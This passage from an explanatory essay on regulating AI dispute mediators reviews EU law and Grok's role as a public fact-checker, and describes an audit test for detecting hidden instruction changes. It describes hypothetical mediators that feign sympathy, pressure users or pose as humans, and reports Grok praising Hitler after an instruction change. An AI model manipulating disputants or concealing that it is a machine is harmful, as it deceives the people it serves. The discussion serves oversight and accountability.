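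An AI mediator's unfair judgment is much harder to sue over. If the mediator suggests that the buyer apologise and accept 20% store credit, that is only a proposal, which the buyer is free to refuse. The operator could use this freedom to refuse, which is meant to protect the parties' self-determination, as its own defence even if the mediator's message pressured a frightened person into a bad agreement.

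### A European right to a human reviewer

The European Union has taken a different approach for consumer disputes. In December 2025 it adopted Directive 2025/2647, which updates the rules for bodies that settle complaints between consumers and traders out of court (European Parliament and Council, *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council amending Directive 2013/11/EU*, 2025). If such a body uses "automated means" in its decision-making process, the amended Article 5 requires it to tell the parties in advance, in a clear and easily accessible way. Either party can then ask for a natural person from the body to review the outcome, and the body must tell them about this right. The reviewer must meet the existing requirements for expertise, independence and impartiality.

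This is better than the AI arbitrator's arrangement in one respect, because the consumer can ask for a review after seeing the result. A buyer who thinks the software ignored the original listing can tell the reviewer, whereas the plasterer can comment on summaries but can't contest the reasoning. The arrangements also differ in cost. The directive's preamble recommends that the procedure be free for consumers or cost no more than a nominal fee.

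The right has gaps. The preamble calls for the use of automated means to be "fully transparent", but the operative article only requires the body to give notice that it uses them. It gives the buyer no right to see the system's instructions or its assessment of each side. The article also doesn't require the reviewer to look at the evidence before reading the automated result, so a reviewer could defer to that result as easily as an arbitrator could defer to a draft.

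Consumers also have to ask for a review to get one. Some will miss the notice, and others won't know they have grounds for complaint. Those who accept a polite but unfair offer may need a review most and be the least likely to request one.

The directive covers bodies that bring the parties together to reach an amicable solution, propose one or impose one, so it includes mediation. It is less clear when an AI mediator is part of a "decision-making process". The preamble defines this as actions that influence whether to take on a dispute or how it ends, and excludes purely administrative or technical tasks. A system that offers a buyer and seller two settlement packages clearly influences how the dispute ends. A system that only asks each side what they want is harder to classify, although its choice of questions could easily change the result. It is also unclear what a reviewer could do about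 a settlement both sides have signed.

An earlier version of the article required notice only for "non-high-risk" automated means, according to Kaztaridou (2025) in *EU modernises consumer dispute resolution*. The adopted article has no such limit, so consumers should also get notice and a review when a dispute resolution body uses a system that the EU's AI law classes as high-risk.

The 2013 directive that it amends excludes complaint systems that traders run themselves. A shop that uses an AI mediator in its own customer service would therefore not have to give the buyer the notice or the review. Member states also don't have to apply the new rules until 32 months after the amending directive enters into force, which means September 2028 at the earliest.

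### Which rules cover a quarrel on a forum?

Two broader EU laws, the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, also bear on AI mediators. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its heaviest duties on a list of high-risk uses. The relevant entry, quoted in Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* (2026), covers systems that help judges research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to a case, or that are used "in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution". Developers of such systems must manage risks and check the quality of their data and the accuracy of the results. Organisations that use them must provide human oversight, keep logs and report serious incidents. These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, to December 2027 at the latest.

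The Act's preamble limits this entry to dispute-resolution bodies whose outcomes have legal effects for the parties. An AI arbitrator in Europe would fit it well, but the bicycle forum's mediator almost certainly wouldn't, because calming Ines and Marek down has no legal effect. A marketplace's mediator is harder to classify. A settlement over a jersey is usually a contract, but a system that suggests a compromise without considering anyone's legal rights may not be applying the law to the facts.

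Since February 2025, the Act has also banned some manipulation. The ban covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision. It applies only if the technique also leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The message with feigned sympathy ("I felt sick when I read about your garage") is deceptive, but persuading Ines to stop posting for one night would rarely cause her significant harm. Harm to other people also counts, so the ban would be more likely to cover a forum that deceived her into withdrawing the fire warning altogether. Most of the manipulation that Noggle, Klenk and others discuss would fall well below the ban's threshold.

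The disclosure duty is more useful here. Developers must design AI systems that interact directly with people to make clear that they are AI, unless this is obvious. The Act's timetable set 2 August 2026 as the start date. A mediator posing as an ordinary forum member would breach this duty. But the duty is owed only to people who interact with the system, so Hannah wouldn't have to be told that software had reworded Craig's message before he sent it.

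The Digital Services Act regulates online platforms' decisions about their users. If a platform removes a post or suspends an account, the user can complain through an internal system. Qualified staff must supervise the decisions on those complaints, and the platform can't rely on automation alone. The user can also go to a certified outside body, although its decision isn't binding. Small companies, which may well include one that runs a bicycle forum, are exempt from these duties.

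| Rule | What it offers a disputant | Does it cover the mediator in Ines and Marek's thread? |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 2025/2647 | Notice of automation and a human review on request | No. They aren't a consumer and a trader with a contract. |
| AI Act, high-risk duties | Human oversight, logs and tested accuracy | Almost certainly not. The mediation has no legal effect. |
| AI Act, ban on manipulation | Protection from seriously harmful deception | Only in extreme cases |
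| AI Act, disclosure duty | Knowledge that the mediator is a machine | Yes |
| Digital Services Act, complaints | A complaint that software alone can't decide | Only if a larger platform removes a post or restricts a user |

Ines has a right to complain if a large platform deletes her warning, and a person has to be involved in the answer. She has no such right if the platform's mediator messages her privately and talks her into deleting it herself, because the platform hasn't restricted anything. Readers lose the warning either way, so a platform that wanted to avoid complaints would have a reason to prefer persuasion.

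General law still applies, but its remedies are slow and the quarrel will be over by the weekend. Ines could use European data-protection law to ask for the personal data the forum holds about her, including any profile built from her old posts. If the mediator falsely wrote that she had invented the fire, she might be able to sue for defamation.

There are reasons not to extend the heavier rules to every forum. Volunteer moderators calm people down all the time without logs or a formal appeal, and requiring trained staff to review each of the mediator's messages would probably end most useful experiments. But members can usually argue with a human moderator and see other people join in. A forum could easily offer something similar by adding an objection button to each of the mediator's messages and naming a moderator to answer objections. If the mediator gets a fact wrong in a thread, the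 correction should appear there.

### When the operator changes the referee

An operator can change all of an AI mediator's messages by editing the model's instructions, while a human reviewer can correct only one message at a time. Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, is the clearest public example. Users who disagree about a post often ask it "is this true?", and it answers publicly in the thread, acting as a referee between strangers.

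*Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) collected 47,899 such requests from January and February 2026. They were a 10% sample of requests containing a few set phrases, which implies a total of about 480,000 over the two months. Of the posts that Grok called true or false, it called 51.4% true. Only 30.4% of its answers named a source or gave a link, so a user who lost an argument because of Grok often had nothing to check.

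It is hard to say how often Grok is right. Wack and Warren cite a study of 188 posts in which the older Grok-3 agreed with professional fact-checkers 57.9% of the time. The fact-checkers agreed with one another only 59.3% of the time, so Grok-3 agreed with them about as often as another professional would have. In Wack and Warren's own 2026 sample, among posts on which a search-based model from Perplexity could reach a conclusion, it reached the same verdict as Grok on 84.2% of those Grok had rated true and 79.8% of those Grok had rated false. Two models can make the same mistake, but these figures don't suggest that Grok answers at random or simply agrees with everyone.

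Grok's standard can change overnight, though. In July 2025, its developer, xAI, instructed it not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. The company deleted the line within days, after Grok had praised Hitler in public replies, and later blamed other instructions for those replies. Users had not agreed to any of these changes. Most would have noticed the praise for Hitler, but a slight change in what Grok treated as well substantiated could have affected thousands of arguments without anyone realising.

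Outsiders can detect some changes of this kind. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, adapted a test that needs no access to the model's instructions. An auditor asks the same open questions several times on two dates. Software converts each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, averages the lists for each date and measures how similar the two averages are. It then shuffles the answers between the dates many times and repeats the comparison:

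p = (shuffles with similarity no higher than the original) / (all shuffles)

If the instructions haven't changed, the original pair should look much like the shuffled ones. If p is below 0.05, the two sets of answers differ more than chance would easily explain. In a test with Grok 4's real instructions, the method caught all 37 changes and raised no false alarms in the 13 comparisons with unchanged instructions.

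An auditor could do this with the bicycle forum's mediator by sending it the same twenty invented quarrels every week. The test wouldn't show whether the new answers were fairer, and an update to the underlying model could also change the answers. But if the mediator became quicker to blame people like Ines, the members would have evidence of a change and could ask the forum to explain it. The forum could make the test unnecessary by publishing the instructions, with the date of every edit and the name of the person who approved it.
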